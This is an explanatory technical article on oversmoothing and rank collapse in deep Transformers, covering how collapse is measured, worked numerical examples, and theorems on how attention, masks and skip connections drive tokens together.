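# Oversmoothing and rank collapse in deep Transformers, and whether reconstruction objectives prevent them

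## Tokens, attention and the ways of measuring collapse

A Transformer, the neural-network architecture behind almost all current language models and many image models, splits its input into tokens (word pieces for text, small square patches for an image). At each layer, it holds one vector for each token, called the token representation. Oversmoothing is the tendency of these representations to become more and more alike from layer to layer in a deep Transformer, until differences that matter for the task are gone. In the extreme case, called rank collapse, the vectors of all the tokens end up along a single line through the origin.

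Researchers usually trace the effect to attention, the operation that passes information between tokens, because it replaces each token's vector with an average over many tokens. Averaging shrinks the differences between tokens, and a deep network does it dozens of times. Yet trained Transformers work, so something must limit the effect, at least in part. It could be the rest of the architecture, the learned weights, or the training objective, since a model that has to reconstruct hidden parts of its input would seem to need tokens that stay distinct.

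The term "oversmoothing" came from graph neural networks, which compute on nodes joined by edges. Li, Han and Wu (2018), in *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning*, showed that a graph convolution smooths features by replacing each node's with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'. A little smoothing helps. On a citation network with 20 labels per class, one layer scored 0.71 with smoothing and 0.53 without, and two layers scored 0.80 and 0.56. But repeated smoothing drives all the nodes in a connected part of the graph towards the same values (or, in the variant that graph convolutions use, towards values proportional to the square root of the node's number of neighbours). On a 34-member social network, with random weights, two layers separated the two groups fairly well, but three or more mixed them. A Transformer resembles a graph neural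 network with an edge between every pair of tokens, except that it computes the strength of each edge afresh from the input.

### What one layer does

Take an input of n tokens with vectors x₁ … xₙ, stacked as the rows of a matrix X. Three learned matrices turn each vector into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The dot product of token i's query with token j's key is a score for how much token i should draw on token j. The softmax function turns the scores into weights, and the output for token i is the weighted sum of the values:

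Aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √m) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ·kₗ / √m)

yᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here m is the dimension of the key vectors, and dividing by √m stops the scores from growing with it. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer with this form of attention. The exponential makes every weight positive, and the denominator makes the weights for each token sum to one. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. So yᵢ is a weighted average of the value vectors, and each of its coordinates lies between the smallest and largest corresponding coordinates of those vectors.

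An example with two tokens, each carrying a single number, shows how averaging in attention can bring tokens closer together. Suppose the numbers are 0 and 10, the values equal the numbers, and the weights are (0.7, 0.3) for one token and (0.4, 0.6) for the other. The outputs are 3 and 6, which shrinks the gap from 10 to 3. A second round with the same weights gives 3.9 and 4.8. Vaswani and colleagues described this drawback as "reduced effective resolution due to averaging attention-weighted positions". To counteract it, they ran several attention operations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own queries, keys and values, and a further learned matrix combines the results. The original model had eight heads of 64 dimensions each, for token vectors of length 512.

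In models that generate text from left to right, a causal mask sets the weights on later tokens to zero, so each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. The remaining weights are still positive and sum to one.

A skip connection adds the layer's input to the attention output, which carries each token's own vector forward. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) describes this as a straight path with attention added to it as a correction. In the two-token example, the skip connection turns the attention outputs 3 and 6 into 0 + 3 = 3 and 10 + 6 = 16. The gap grows from 10 to 13, but the mean grows faster, from 5 to 9.5, so the gap relative to the mean falls from 2 to about 1.4. Without the skip connection it would fall to 0.67. An operation is called a low-pass filter, a term borrowed from signal processing, if repeating it shrinks differences relative to the common mean.

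A feed-forward layer follows attention. It is a small network that processes each token separately with the same weights. Vaswani and colleagues used two linear maps with a step between them that sets negative numbers to zero, and added a skip connection around this layer too. Because the layer is nonlinear, it can push two nearby tokens apart, but it cannot separate identical tokens, since equal inputs give equal outputs.

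Normalisation keeps the vectors at a workable size. Layer normalisation subtracts from a vector the average of its own entries and divides by their spread; a common simpler version, RMSNorm, only rescales. Neither subtracts the average over tokens, a point that matters for the measures below. As *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) sets out, the original Transformer and the language model BERT normalise after adding the skip connection (post-LN). Most later models, among them the GPT series and the standard Vision Transformer, normalise only the input to each branch (pre-LN):

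X ← X + Attention(Norm(X))

X ← X + FeedForward(Norm(X))

In the pre-LN arrangement nothing rescales the vectors on the skip path itself, so some of them can become very long.

### Three meanings of "the tokens have become alike"

Researchers do not use the terms for collapse consistently. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) treats rank collapse, oversmoothing and token uniformity as names for one problem. *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner, 2024) sorts the earlier literature into three definitions, from strictest to loosest. Input convergence means that all tokens approach the same vector. Angle convergence means that the angle between tokens approaches zero, so (1, 0) and (3, 0) count as alike. Rank collapse means that the matrix X approaches rank one, a condition that (1,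 0) and (−1, 0) satisfy although they point in opposite directions. Tokens that meet a stricter definition also meet the looser ones, but a proof or measurement of rank collapse does not establish that the tokens have converged to the same vector.

Each definition has its own measure. For input convergence it is the distance from the nearest matrix with identical rows. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, the paper that proved convergence to rank one for attention on its own, define it as the size of what is left of X after subtracting the best single vector from every row. If size means the root of the summed squares, the best single vector is the mean token x̄, and the distance becomes, as Wu and colleagues write it in matrix form:

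d(X) = √( Σᵢ ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² )

For angles the measure is token similarity, the mean cosine over all pairs of different tokens:

sim(X) = 2 / (n(n−1)) · Σ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ), summed over pairs i < j

Rank is harder, because the exact rank of a matrix counts even directions that contain nothing but rounding error. The usual way out starts from the singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, which give the strength of the matrix along successive perpendicular directions. Effective rank in its entropy form, which Dovonon and colleagues take from Roy and Vetterli's work of 2007, turns them into shares and takes the exponential of the entropy:

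erank(X) = exp( −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ ), with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σⱼ σⱼ

If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the result is k. The variance-threshold form instead counts how many leading directions make up a fraction θ of the total, as in *Transferable reconstruction of equilibria in network dynamics from sentinel nodes* (2026), a paper from another field that sets the common variants side by side:

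r(θ) = the smallest r for which σ₁² + … + σᵣ² ≥ θ · Σᵢ σᵢ²

The choice of θ is arbitrary. Stable rank has no threshold:

srank(X) = Σᵢ σᵢ² / σ₁²

### How these numbers mislead

High cosine similarity between tokens does not necessarily mean that information has been lost, because the tokens may share a large common component and still differ in useful ways. For example, the tokens (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 99/101, or about 0.98, which many readers would call collapse. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are exact opposites. A later layer that uses only the second coordinate can tell the original tokens apart without error.

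| Measure | (10, 1) and (10, −1) | After subtracting the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Token similarity | 0.98 | −1 |
| Effective rank, entropy of σ | 1.36 | 1 |
| Effective rank, entropy of σ² | 1.06 | 1 |
| Effective rank, 95% threshold | 1 | 1 |
| Stable rank | 1.01 | 1 |
| Distance from identical rows | 1.41 | 1.41 |

The example has some basis in trained language models. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026), in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention*, found that tokens in these models typically have positive cosine similarity across the layers. They model each normalised token as a shared mean plus a deviation, and raw token similarity mixes the two.

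Centring (subtracting the mean token first) also has drawbacks. It makes the pair of tokens above indistinguishable from the pair (1000, 1) and (1000, −1), although the second pair is relatively much closer together. It also changes what a rank of one means. Two centred tokens always lie on one line, so the right-hand column of the table shows a rank of 1 throughout, even for very different tokens. This limit no longer matters with hundreds of tokens, but a centred rank near one still shows that the differences run along a single direction and doesn't measure their size. These drawbacks are relevant to *Force without transmission* (Hofmann and Mäder, 2026), which centres the tokens before computing stable rank.

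Two papers can also use "effective rank" for different quantities, so their numbers are comparable only if the methods match. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026), a study of video and multimodal models, computes two versions, one from raw singular values without centring and one from squared singular values after centring and rescaling every coordinate. Squaring gives the leading direction more weight, which accounts for the drop from 1.36 to 1.06 in the table.

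A single very long vector causes a worse error, because it can make the rank low even when the tokens are distinct. Consider the tokens (1000, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Every pair is at right angles, so token similarity is zero, yet the stable rank is 1.000002. In *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in language models. In the middle layers, the vector of the first token, which marks the beginning of the text, grew by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, and the entropy of the squared singular values dropped at the same layers. When they removed the feed-forward update that produces the long vector in one model, LLaMA3 8B, the entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. A low rank in the middle of a language model may thus come from one outlying token while the others remain distinct.

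The distance d(X) has the opposite weakness, since it depends on scale. Dividing every vector by a thousand also divides d(X) by a thousand, though no angle changes. Roth's doctoral thesis, *Towards Understanding and Avoiding Limitations of Convolutions on Graphs* (2025), attributes several contradictory definitions in the graph literature to this confusion between shrinking and converging vectors. Dividing d(X) by the size of the mean part removes the dependence on scale. Dovonon and colleagues use a ratio of this kind, which is 0.1 for the two tokens in the table.

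Papers also differ, though less, in how they compute token similarity. *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which calls high similarity within one input "embedding condensation", averages over all n² pairs, including each token with itself. Those self-pairs always have cosine 1, so two tokens at right angles get an average of 0.5, while the formula above gives 0. For a hundred tokens all at right angles to each other, the average is 0.01, so the difference hardly matters.

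The measures are all computed without reference to a task, so none can show whether smoothing did harm. *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations* (2026) cites an argument that smoothing helps by removing noise and hurts by mixing things that should stay separate, and that it becomes a problem only when the mixing dominates. The early gains on the citation network fit that account. Very similar patch representations may do no harm in an image classifier that needs one label per picture. Dense tasks such as segmentation are a stricter test because they need an answer for each patch or pixel.

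### Training objectives

Masked reconstruction hides part of the input and trains the model to predict it from the rest. The target may be the raw pixels (pixel reconstruction, as in the image models MAE and SimMIM), the missing words (as in BERT), or features that another network computes from the full input (latent reconstruction, as in iBOT).

Contrastive learning trains a model to give similar vectors to two altered views of the same image, such as two crops, and dissimilar vectors to different images.

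Self-distillation trains a student network to match the output of a teacher, which is a slowly updated copy of the student. The two usually receive different views of the same image, and training requires no labels or pairs of different images.

### Other things called collapse

At least five other phenomena share the vocabulary, and some of them share the formulas.

Attention-entropy collapse concerns the weights Aᵢⱼ, not the token vectors. In *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse*, Zhai, Likhomanenko and colleagues (2023) compute the entropy −Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ log Aᵢⱼ for each token, which is zero when all the weight falls on one token and largest when the weight is spread evenly. They found that very low entropy accompanies an oscillating or diverging loss. They also note that the attention matrix keeps a high rank and gradients tend to become large, whereas in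 rank collapse the gradients for queries and keys vanish. The networks that Hofmann and Mäder drove into rank collapse had nearly uniform attention, with entropy at 0.94 to 0.99 of its maximum, compared with 0.65 to 0.69 in healthy networks. However, low entropy does not guarantee distinct outputs, because entropy is zero both when each token attends only to itself, so that attention averages nothing, and when every token attends only to the same token, so that all the attention outputs are identical.

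Layers can also become redundant with one another, which is measured by comparing different layers, whereas oversmoothing is measured by comparing tokens within one layer. Dovonon and colleagues credit Zhou and colleagues (2021) with observing that self-attention layers grow more similar with depth. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues cite an argument by Csordás and colleagues (2025) that deep language models make poor use of their later layers. Redundancy does not imply oversmoothing, because a layer that leaves its input unchanged is redundant but keeps the tokens as distinct as they were.

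Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, use "representational collapse" to mean that two different inputs give the final token almost the same vector. They proved that this happens for certain pairs of sequences once they are long enough, so that at finite numerical precision the model has to continue both in the same way. When they gave Gemini 1.5 a long run of ones ending in a zero and asked for the last element, it began to output "one" at around 300 elements. The collapse comes from increasing the sequence length, with the number of layers held fixed. Over-squashing, a related term from graph networks, means the loss of information when too much of it has to fit into one vector. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, attributes it to the pattern of connections, whereas oversmoothing comes with depth.

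Dimensional collapse is the easiest to confuse with rank collapse, because researchers measure both with the same effective-rank formulas. For dimensional collapse, though, the rows of the matrix are vectors from many inputs, often one per image across a whole dataset. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) found that contrastive training can leave these vectors in a small part of the available space. *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) describes this collapse as redundancy between the dimensions of the representation, and reports that measures of it track performance on later tasks fairly well.

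In the extreme case, complete collapse, the network gives every input the same vector. Self-supervised methods have to guard against this because a constant output makes any two views of an image match perfectly. Contrastive learning does so by pushing the vectors of different images apart. In self-distillation, the outputs of a student and a teacher would match if both networks produced the same constant, even though neither had learned anything.

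Collapse within an input and collapse across inputs can occur independently. A network that gave every photograph the same set of 196 well-separated patch vectors would show no oversmoothing, but the vectors would carry no information about the photograph. Another network could fill all 196 positions with one vector that encodes the image's category, and it would still classify images correctly even though the tokens within each image were identical.

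## Proofs that attention on its own makes tokens converge

Suppose three tokens carry the numbers 3, 2 and 1, and each token puts an attention weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.2 on each of the other two. The values equal the numbers, and there is no skip connection. One layer of attention turns the numbers into 2.4, 2 and 1.6. A second layer with the same weights gives 2.16, 2 and 1.84, and a third gives 2.064, 2 and 1.936. The mean stays at 2, and each layer shrinks the deviations from it to 0.4 times their previous size.

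The factor 0.4 is an eigenvalue of the attention matrix, a number by which the matrix multiplies certain vectors (its eigenvectors) without otherwise changing them. The vector (1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue 1, since averaging equal numbers changes nothing. Deviations that sum to zero, such as (1, 0, −1), have eigenvalue 0.4. They form a two-dimensional space, so the three eigenvalues are 1, 0.4 and 0.4.

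A simpler argument gives the same factor. Each output equals 0.6 times the plain mean of the three tokens plus 0.4 times the token's own number. For the first token that is 0.6 · 2 + 0.4 · 3 = 2.4. The mean adds the same amount to all three tokens, so the differences between them shrink to 0.4 times their previous size. More generally, if every weight among n tokens is at least ε, each layer multiplies the gap between the largest and smallest numbers by at most 1 − nε. Here ε is 0.2, which again gives 0.4.

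In real Transformers, the attention matrix is rarely symmetric and changes from layer to layer, a mask may set some weights to zero, and a value matrix transforms the vectors. Each proof below allows for some of these complications and assumes the others are absent.

### Attention as a low-pass filter

The example is typical of any attention matrix that a network applies over and over, as Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis*, proved. They take one coordinate of all n tokens as a vector z and split it in two. The constant part, DC[z], has the mean of z in every entry, and HC[z] is the remainder. A map f is a low-pass filter if, for every z,

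‖HC[fᵗ(z)]‖ / ‖DC[fᵗ(z)]‖ → 0 as t → ∞

where fᵗ means f applied t times. Their theorem is that every matrix A produced by a softmax is a low-pass filter, whatever the scores inside the softmax were.

The proof starts from the facts that all entries of A are positive and each row sums to one. Because the rows sum to one, A maps the all-ones vector to itself, so 1 is an eigenvalue. Because the entries are also positive, the Perron–Frobenius theorem implies that every other eigenvalue has an absolute value below 1. Repeated multiplication by A therefore keeps the component that belongs to eigenvalue 1 and shrinks all the others to zero. In the limit, every entry of Aᵗz equals the same number u·z, where u is a vector of positive weights that sum to one, so the differences between tokens vanish.

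The common number u·z is a weighted average of the entries of z, which may differ from the plain mean. Wang and colleagues also treat A as the transition matrix of a random walk over the tokens, so u gives the long-run share of time that the walk spends at each token. A token that receives a lot of attention therefore counts for more in the average. The phrase "for every z" should exclude inputs with u·z = 0, because their constant part vanishes as well. In the three-token example, the numbers 1, 0 and −1 have mean zero at every layer, so the ratio in the definition never becomes small. The probability that a randomly chosen input has u·z exactly equal to 0 is zero.

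"High frequency" is a misleading name for HC. Wang and colleagues apply a Fourier transform across the tokens, which writes a sequence as a sum of waves, and then put every wave except the constant one into HC. A slow change in brightness across a photograph therefore counts as high-frequency, as does the texture of grass. Their appendix shows that HC[z] is z minus its mean, so for the whole token matrix the size of HC is d(X), the distance from identical rows.

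So the theorem does not imply that attention blurs an image by removing fine detail first, and attention can remove coarse patterns first instead. For example, suppose each patch in a row of four puts a weight of 0.4 on itself, 0.4 on the patch two places away and 0.1 on each of the other two. One layer then shrinks the fine pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) to 0.6 of its size and removes the coarse pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) completely.

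A more serious limit is that the theorem covers the attention matrix without the value matrix. For example, if two tokens are (10, 1) and (10, −1), and each gives a weight of 0.7 to its own vector and 0.3 to the other's, attention alone multiplies their difference by 0.4 at each layer. With a value matrix that leaves the first coordinate unchanged and triples the second, the shared 10 stays the same, but the difference is multiplied by 0.4 · 3 = 1.2 at each layer. If the attention weights stay fixed, the tokens after 20 layers are about (10, 38) and (10, −38), even though the attention matrix is still a low-pass filter.

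For a full attention layer with values, Wang and colleagues prove a bound instead:

d(AXW) ≤ √( n·e²ᵅ / (e²ᵅ + n − 1) ) · ‖W‖ · d(X)

Here W is the value matrix, ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, and α is the largest absolute attention score. The square root rises from 1 when all scores are zero towards √n as they grow, so the bound guarantees shrinkage only if the value matrix itself shrinks vectors. To guarantee shrinkage for any scores, ‖W‖ must be below 1/√n, or 0.071 for an image of 196 patches. Weights that small also shrink the mean token, so a falling d(X) would not show that the tokens had become alike relative to their size. The bound is also loose. When all scores are zero, every token receives the same average and all differences disappear in one layer, but the formula only limits them to ‖W‖ · d(X).

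Wang and colleagues observed this decay in practice. When they removed the skip connections from DeiT-S, a trained 12-layer vision Transformer, the differences between tokens fell roughly exponentially with depth.

### Changing weights and masks

A Transformer computes a new attention matrix at every layer. Wang and colleagues address this with a corollary that the product of several softmax matrices is also a low-pass filter, because it too has positive entries and rows that sum to one. The corollary covers a block of different layers that repeats forever, but not an endless series of layers that never repeats. Suppose two tokens put a weight of 1/4 on each other at the first layer, 1/16 at the second, 1/64 at the third, and so on. The layers multiply the gap between the tokens by 0.5, 0.875, 0.969, and so on. The product of these factors is about 0.42, so the tokens never merge even though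 every matrix is a low-pass filter.

To rule this out, a proof needs a positive lower bound on the attention weights that holds at all depths. Wu and colleagues derive one from assumptions about the learned matrices, and their result also covers masked attention. Their network has one attention head per layer and no skip connections, feed-forward layers or normalisation. They assume that every token may attend to itself, that the query and key matrices stay below some fixed size at all layers, and that the product of all the value matrices up to any depth stays bounded. The last assumption excludes the tripling matrix above. Otherwise the learned matrices may differ from layer to layer. Under these assumptions the token vectors stay bounded, so the scores do too, and every attention weight that the mask permits stays above some positive ε.

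Wu and colleagues describe the mask as a graph, with an arrow from token j to token i wherever i may attend to j. The theorem requires a centre, meaning a token from which arrows lead to every other token, directly or through intermediate ones. The radius r is the number of steps from the centre to the farthest token (if there are several centres, the smallest such number). After t layers,

d(Xₜ) ≤ C · (1 − εʳ)^(t/r)

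for some constant C. The distance therefore goes to zero exponentially. Dong and colleagues' earlier proof needed every token to attend to every other, so it did not apply to the GPT family.

With a causal mask the centre is the first token, and r is 1. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 show what happens. Let each token spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it:

| Layer | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
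|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.75 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.875 | 2.75 |

The first token can attend only to itself, so it stays at 3 and the others approach it. Without a mask, the same three numbers converged to their mean of 2. The order of the tokens therefore determines what they converge to in a causal network, and the later tokens lose their content.

Masks that restrict attention to nearby tokens have a larger radius r, for which the formula gives a slower rate of convergence. Wu and colleagues see this as an argument for local attention. If each of 128 tokens attends only to itself and its immediate neighbours, r is 64, and with ε at 1/3 the factor 1 − εʳ differs from 1 only in the thirty-first decimal place. The theorem therefore guarantees practically no convergence at realistic depths. This is expected, because in 12 layers information travels at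 most 12 positions, so tokens at opposite ends of the text share no input.

Even for a causal mask, the guaranteed rate is far too slow to predict how fast tokens converge. With 1,000 tokens, the smallest weight is at most 0.001, and at 0.001 the bound takes about 690 layers to fall by half. But evenly spread causal attention halves the second token's distance from the first at every layer, as the table shows. The theorem establishes where the tokens end up in the limit, but their speed is better measured by experiment. Wu and colleagues measured it on 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens each, using BERT reduced to its attention layers. The distance fell exponentially under all four masks they tried, though more slowly under the local ones. Sharper attention also slowed the fall, mainly in the early layers and when tokens could attend to the whole text. This agrees with the formula, in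 which ε is largest when attention is uniform.

### Why the collapse can accelerate

The results so far guarantee that each layer removes at least a fixed share of the differences between tokens. Dong and colleagues proved that this share can grow from layer to layer. Similar tokens have similar queries, so their attention weights are also similar. If all tokens used the same weights, they would all receive the same average and become identical in one layer.

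Their network consists of L attention layers with H heads each, again with no skip connections and no feed-forward layers. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, and each head multiplies the tokens by an attention matrix A from the left and a weight matrix W from the right. Substituting each layer into the next gives one term for every way of choosing one head per layer:

X_L = Σ over paths (A_L ⋯ A₁) X (W₁ ⋯ W_L) + a vector common to all tokens

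Choosing one head in each layer defines a path, and a network with L layers of H heads is a sum of Hᴸ paths. With 12 layers of 12 heads, there are about 8.9 trillion. The product of the attention matrices along a path is also a matrix of weights whose rows sum to one, so each path acts like a deep network with a single head. Adding layers creates more paths but also makes each one longer, and the differences between tokens shrink so fast along long paths that the larger number of paths does not compensate.

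To see how fast, write each token as a common vector plus a remainder, xᵢ = x + Rᵢ. The score between tokens i and j then splits into four parts. One of them is a constant and another depends only on i; the softmax cancels both, because adding the same number to all of a token's scores leaves its weights unchanged. A third part depends only on j, so it affects every token's weights in the same way. The fourth is the product of Rᵢ and Rⱼ through the query and key matrices, and only this part can make one token's attention pattern differ from another's. It is quadratic in the remainders. The outputs differ by these differences in pattern multiplied by the differences between the values, which are themselves proportional to R. The result is a cubic bound for one layer:

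‖R_new‖ ≤ c · ‖R‖³, with c = 4βH / √m

As before, m is the dimension of the keys. The number β is an upper limit, over all heads and layers, on the product of the sizes of the query-key weights and the value weights. Dong and colleagues measure the size of R by an unusual quantity, the square root of the largest column sum times the largest row sum of absolute entries. Applying the bound L times gives

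‖R_L‖ ≤ c^((3ᴸ − 1)/2) · ‖R₀‖^(3ᴸ), or equivalently √c·‖R_L‖ ≤ (√c·‖R₀‖)^(3ᴸ)

The decay is called doubly exponential because the exponent grows exponentially with depth. If √c·‖R₀‖ starts at 0.9, the right-hand side is 0.73 after one layer, 0.39 after two, 0.058 after three and 0.0002 after four. Shrinking by a constant factor of 0.9 per layer would leave 66% of the starting value after four layers.

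If √c·‖R₀‖ starts at 1.1 instead, the same formula gives 1.3, 2.4, 13 and about 2,250, and an upper bound that rises like this does not restrict the tokens. The bound therefore guarantees convergence only if √c·‖R₀‖ is below 1. Dong and colleagues state the condition as c < 1, and for a single head they add that the remainder must be small. But c < 1 is not enough, because with c at 0.5 and a starting remainder of 2, the product is 1.41. The condition is very strict for realistic sizes. For 128 tokens of 768 coordinates, with every coordinate differing by 1 from that of the common vector, the size of R₀ is about 314, so c would have to be below about 0.00001.

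Dong and colleagues call their estimate pessimistic because collapse in their experiments was much more widespread than the bound guarantees. In one test, they trained a single layer to predict the next points on two circular arcs, then repeatedly fed its output back in, which is equivalent to a deep network with the same weights at each layer. Without skip connections or a feed-forward part, the two points drifted together when the layer was 32 units wide. At 128 units, where the initial weights have a larger β, the drift was hardly visible. The weaker drift at larger β is consistent with the theorem, but the experiment doesn't test the exponent.

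The published proof also has gaps. Wang and colleagues found that one step holds only if the relevant scores differ by at most 1 within a row, and Dong and colleagues confirmed that they had left out this assumption. Wang and colleagues also gave a counterexample to another step, an inequality between matrix norms, in which the side that should be smaller is 4 and the other is 3. The theorem could still be true, because the counterexample disproves only that step.

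The cubic dependence can be proved without the disputed steps. Shifting a token's scores by at most δ changes its attention weights by at most δ in total. So if every token lies within a distance ρ of some common vector, one single-head layer brings every token within ‖W_QK‖ · ‖W‖ · ρ³ / √m of a new common vector, where W_QK is the combined query-key matrix and the norms are again the largest stretch factors. Tokens that start close together therefore collapse at an accelerating rate if the weights are of moderate size. The constant in the original bound and how close the tokens must start remain uncertain.

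### Tokens as particles on a sphere

Another group of proofs treats depth as time and tokens as moving particles. Each token is a vector of length 1, so it lies on a sphere, and it moves in the direction that attention pulls it:

dxᵢ/dt = the part of Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ V xⱼ that is perpendicular to xᵢ

V is the value matrix, and dropping the part parallel to xᵢ keeps the length at 1. The equation adds a small change to each token instead of replacing it, so the model already contains a skip connection, and the fixed length is a simple form of normalisation. It also makes many simplifications. *Asymptotic Analysis of Discrete-Time Self-Attention Dynamics in Transformers* (Altafini, 2026) lists the usual ones: one head, the same weights at every layer, no mask, no positional encoding, value and query-key matrices of a special form, and no feed-forward layer. Without the fixed length, all the tokens may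 shrink to zero or grow without limit, depending on the weights, according to *Dynamical Properties of Tokens in Self-Attention and Effects of Positional Encoding* (2025).

In *The emergence of clusters in self-attention dynamics*, Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023) proved that when every layer has the same weights, tokens gather around a limiting shape whose type depends on the eigenvalues of the value matrix. Where the clusters form still depends on the input tokens. When tokens are single numbers, the attention matrix approaches a low-rank matrix of zeros and ones, in which a few leading tokens receive all the attention.

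*Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model* (Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues, 2024) proved that the tokens eventually collapse to a single point but can first stay near several clusters for an exponentially long time. The wait is long because of the exponential in the softmax. Suppose V is the identity, the score is β times the dot product of two tokens, and the tokens form two equal clusters at right angles. Each token then gives 1/(1 + eᵝ) of its attention to the other cluster, which is 27% for β = 1 and 0.0045% for β = 10. If one layer counts as one unit of time, each cluster needs about 380 layers to move by a single degree when β = 10. After a long wait, the clusters merge in sudden steps, with little change between steps.

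A network of ordinary depth, with 50 or 100 layers, may therefore end with its tokens still in several clusters, even though the limit theorems imply that they would merge given enough time. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025), an overview of this work, distinguishes regimes in which representations collapse from regimes that preserve several clusters. Tokens within a cluster have still lost what distinguished them from one another, so oversmoothing can occur within each cluster even when the clusters persist for a long time.

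Other results need fewer restrictions on the queries and keys. *Consensus Is All You Get* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and Tabuada, 2025) proves under several sets of assumptions that all tokens converge to each other, which control theorists call consensus. For attention without a mask, one of its theorems allows any number of heads and lets the query and key matrices change with depth. The theorem requires that V is the identity and that all tokens start in one hemisphere, meaning that some direction has a positive dot product with every token. The hemisphere condition is mild. Wu and colleagues point out that it holds whenever the tokens are linearly independent, as random tokens are if there are no more of them than dimensions. It also holds whenever all pairs of tokens have positive cosine similarity, which Súkeník and colleagues found to be typical of trained language models. The condition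 on V is much more restrictive, since there is no reason to expect a trained model to have an identity value matrix.

Under a causal mask, a proof can treat the tokens one at a time, in order. The first token depends only on itself. Once it has settled, its influence on the second is nearly constant, and the same argument then applies to the third and later tokens. Karagodin and colleagues (2024), in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, used this order to prove that, when V is the identity, almost every starting position leads to a single cluster. Their proof needs no hemisphere condition and allows arbitrary queries and keys. With this V, the first token never moves, so the cluster forms at its position, as in the table of three numbers above.

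If V is not the identity, it also moves each token independently of the others. It amplifies the token's component along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, which turns the token towards that eigenvector or its exact opposite, whichever is closer. Earlier tokens attract the token if the largest eigenvalue is positive and repel it if it is negative. From this, Karagodin and colleagues conjectured that for a value matrix with distinct positive eigenvalues, the tokens end up in two clusters at opposite points of the sphere. Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) proved a version of this in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention*. Their value matrix may change with depth, but it must be symmetric, with distinct eigenvalues and fixed eigenvectors. They also showed that the conclusion is generally false if the largest eigenvalue is zero or negative.

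| Result | Mask | Value matrix | Starting tokens | End state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rodríguez Abella and colleagues | None | Identity | In one hemisphere | One point |
| Rodríguez Abella and colleagues | Causal | Symmetric, may change with depth | In one hemisphere | One point, at the leading eigenvector |
| Karagodin and colleagues | Causal | Identity | Almost any | One point, at the first token |
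| Nguyen and colleagues | Causal | Symmetric with fixed eigenvectors, positive largest eigenvalue, may change with depth | Almost any | Two opposite points |

The end state with two opposite clusters is a rank collapse that the average cosine similarity between tokens would not reveal. Each token retains only one bit of information, which is which of the two points it is at. If 100 tokens divide evenly between the points, pairs on the same side have cosine 1 and pairs on opposite sides have cosine −1, so the mean over all pairs is −0.01, about the same as for random vectors.

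The mathematics therefore does not always lead to consensus. The survey *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026) says that "all the results to date suggest model collapse", but notes that a fully general analysis is still missing. Nguyen and colleagues' theorem fits that view only if collapse means low rank. They also studied a simplified equation for a token whose equilibrium point moves as the weights change with depth. If this point moves fast enough, the token can become trapped at an intermediate position and reach neither of the two poles. This matters because trained Transformers have different weights at each layer, whereas most of the clustering proofs, as *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers* (2026) points out, use the same weights throughout. Karagodin and colleagues expected the value matrix alone to determine the kind of end state, regardless of the queries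 and keys. *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (2026) also challenges this expectation, with stable clusters in causal attention that the eigenvalues of the value matrix do not explain.

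## Proofs about the complete Transformer block

In a Transformer, attention adds to each token's vector instead of replacing it. This changes the result in the earlier example, where three tokens have the numbers 3, 2 and 1, and each puts a weight of 0.6 on itself and 0.2 on each of the others. Attention alone keeps the mean and shrinks the deviations from it to 0.4 times their size. If each layer instead multiplies the attention output by a value weight w and adds the result to the original numbers, it multiplies the mean by 1 + w and the deviations by 1 + 0.4w.

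| | w = 1 | w = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Factor for the mean | 2 | 0.5 |
| Factor for the deviations | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Tokens after one layer | 5.4, 4, 2.6 | 1.8, 1, 0.2 |
| Tokens after two layers | 9.96, 8, 6.04 | 1.14, 0.5, −0.14 |
| Largest gap divided by the mean, at the start | 1 | 1 |
| The same after ten layers | 0.03 | 110 |

With w = 1, the tokens become alike relative to their size, as in the earlier two-token example with a skip connection. With w = −0.5, each layer subtracts half of the attention output from each token. This removes half of the common part but only a fifth of the deviations, so the deviations come to dominate and the tokens become less alike relative to their size. The absolute gap still shrinks, from 2 to 1.6 to 1.28, so d(X) falls at every layer.

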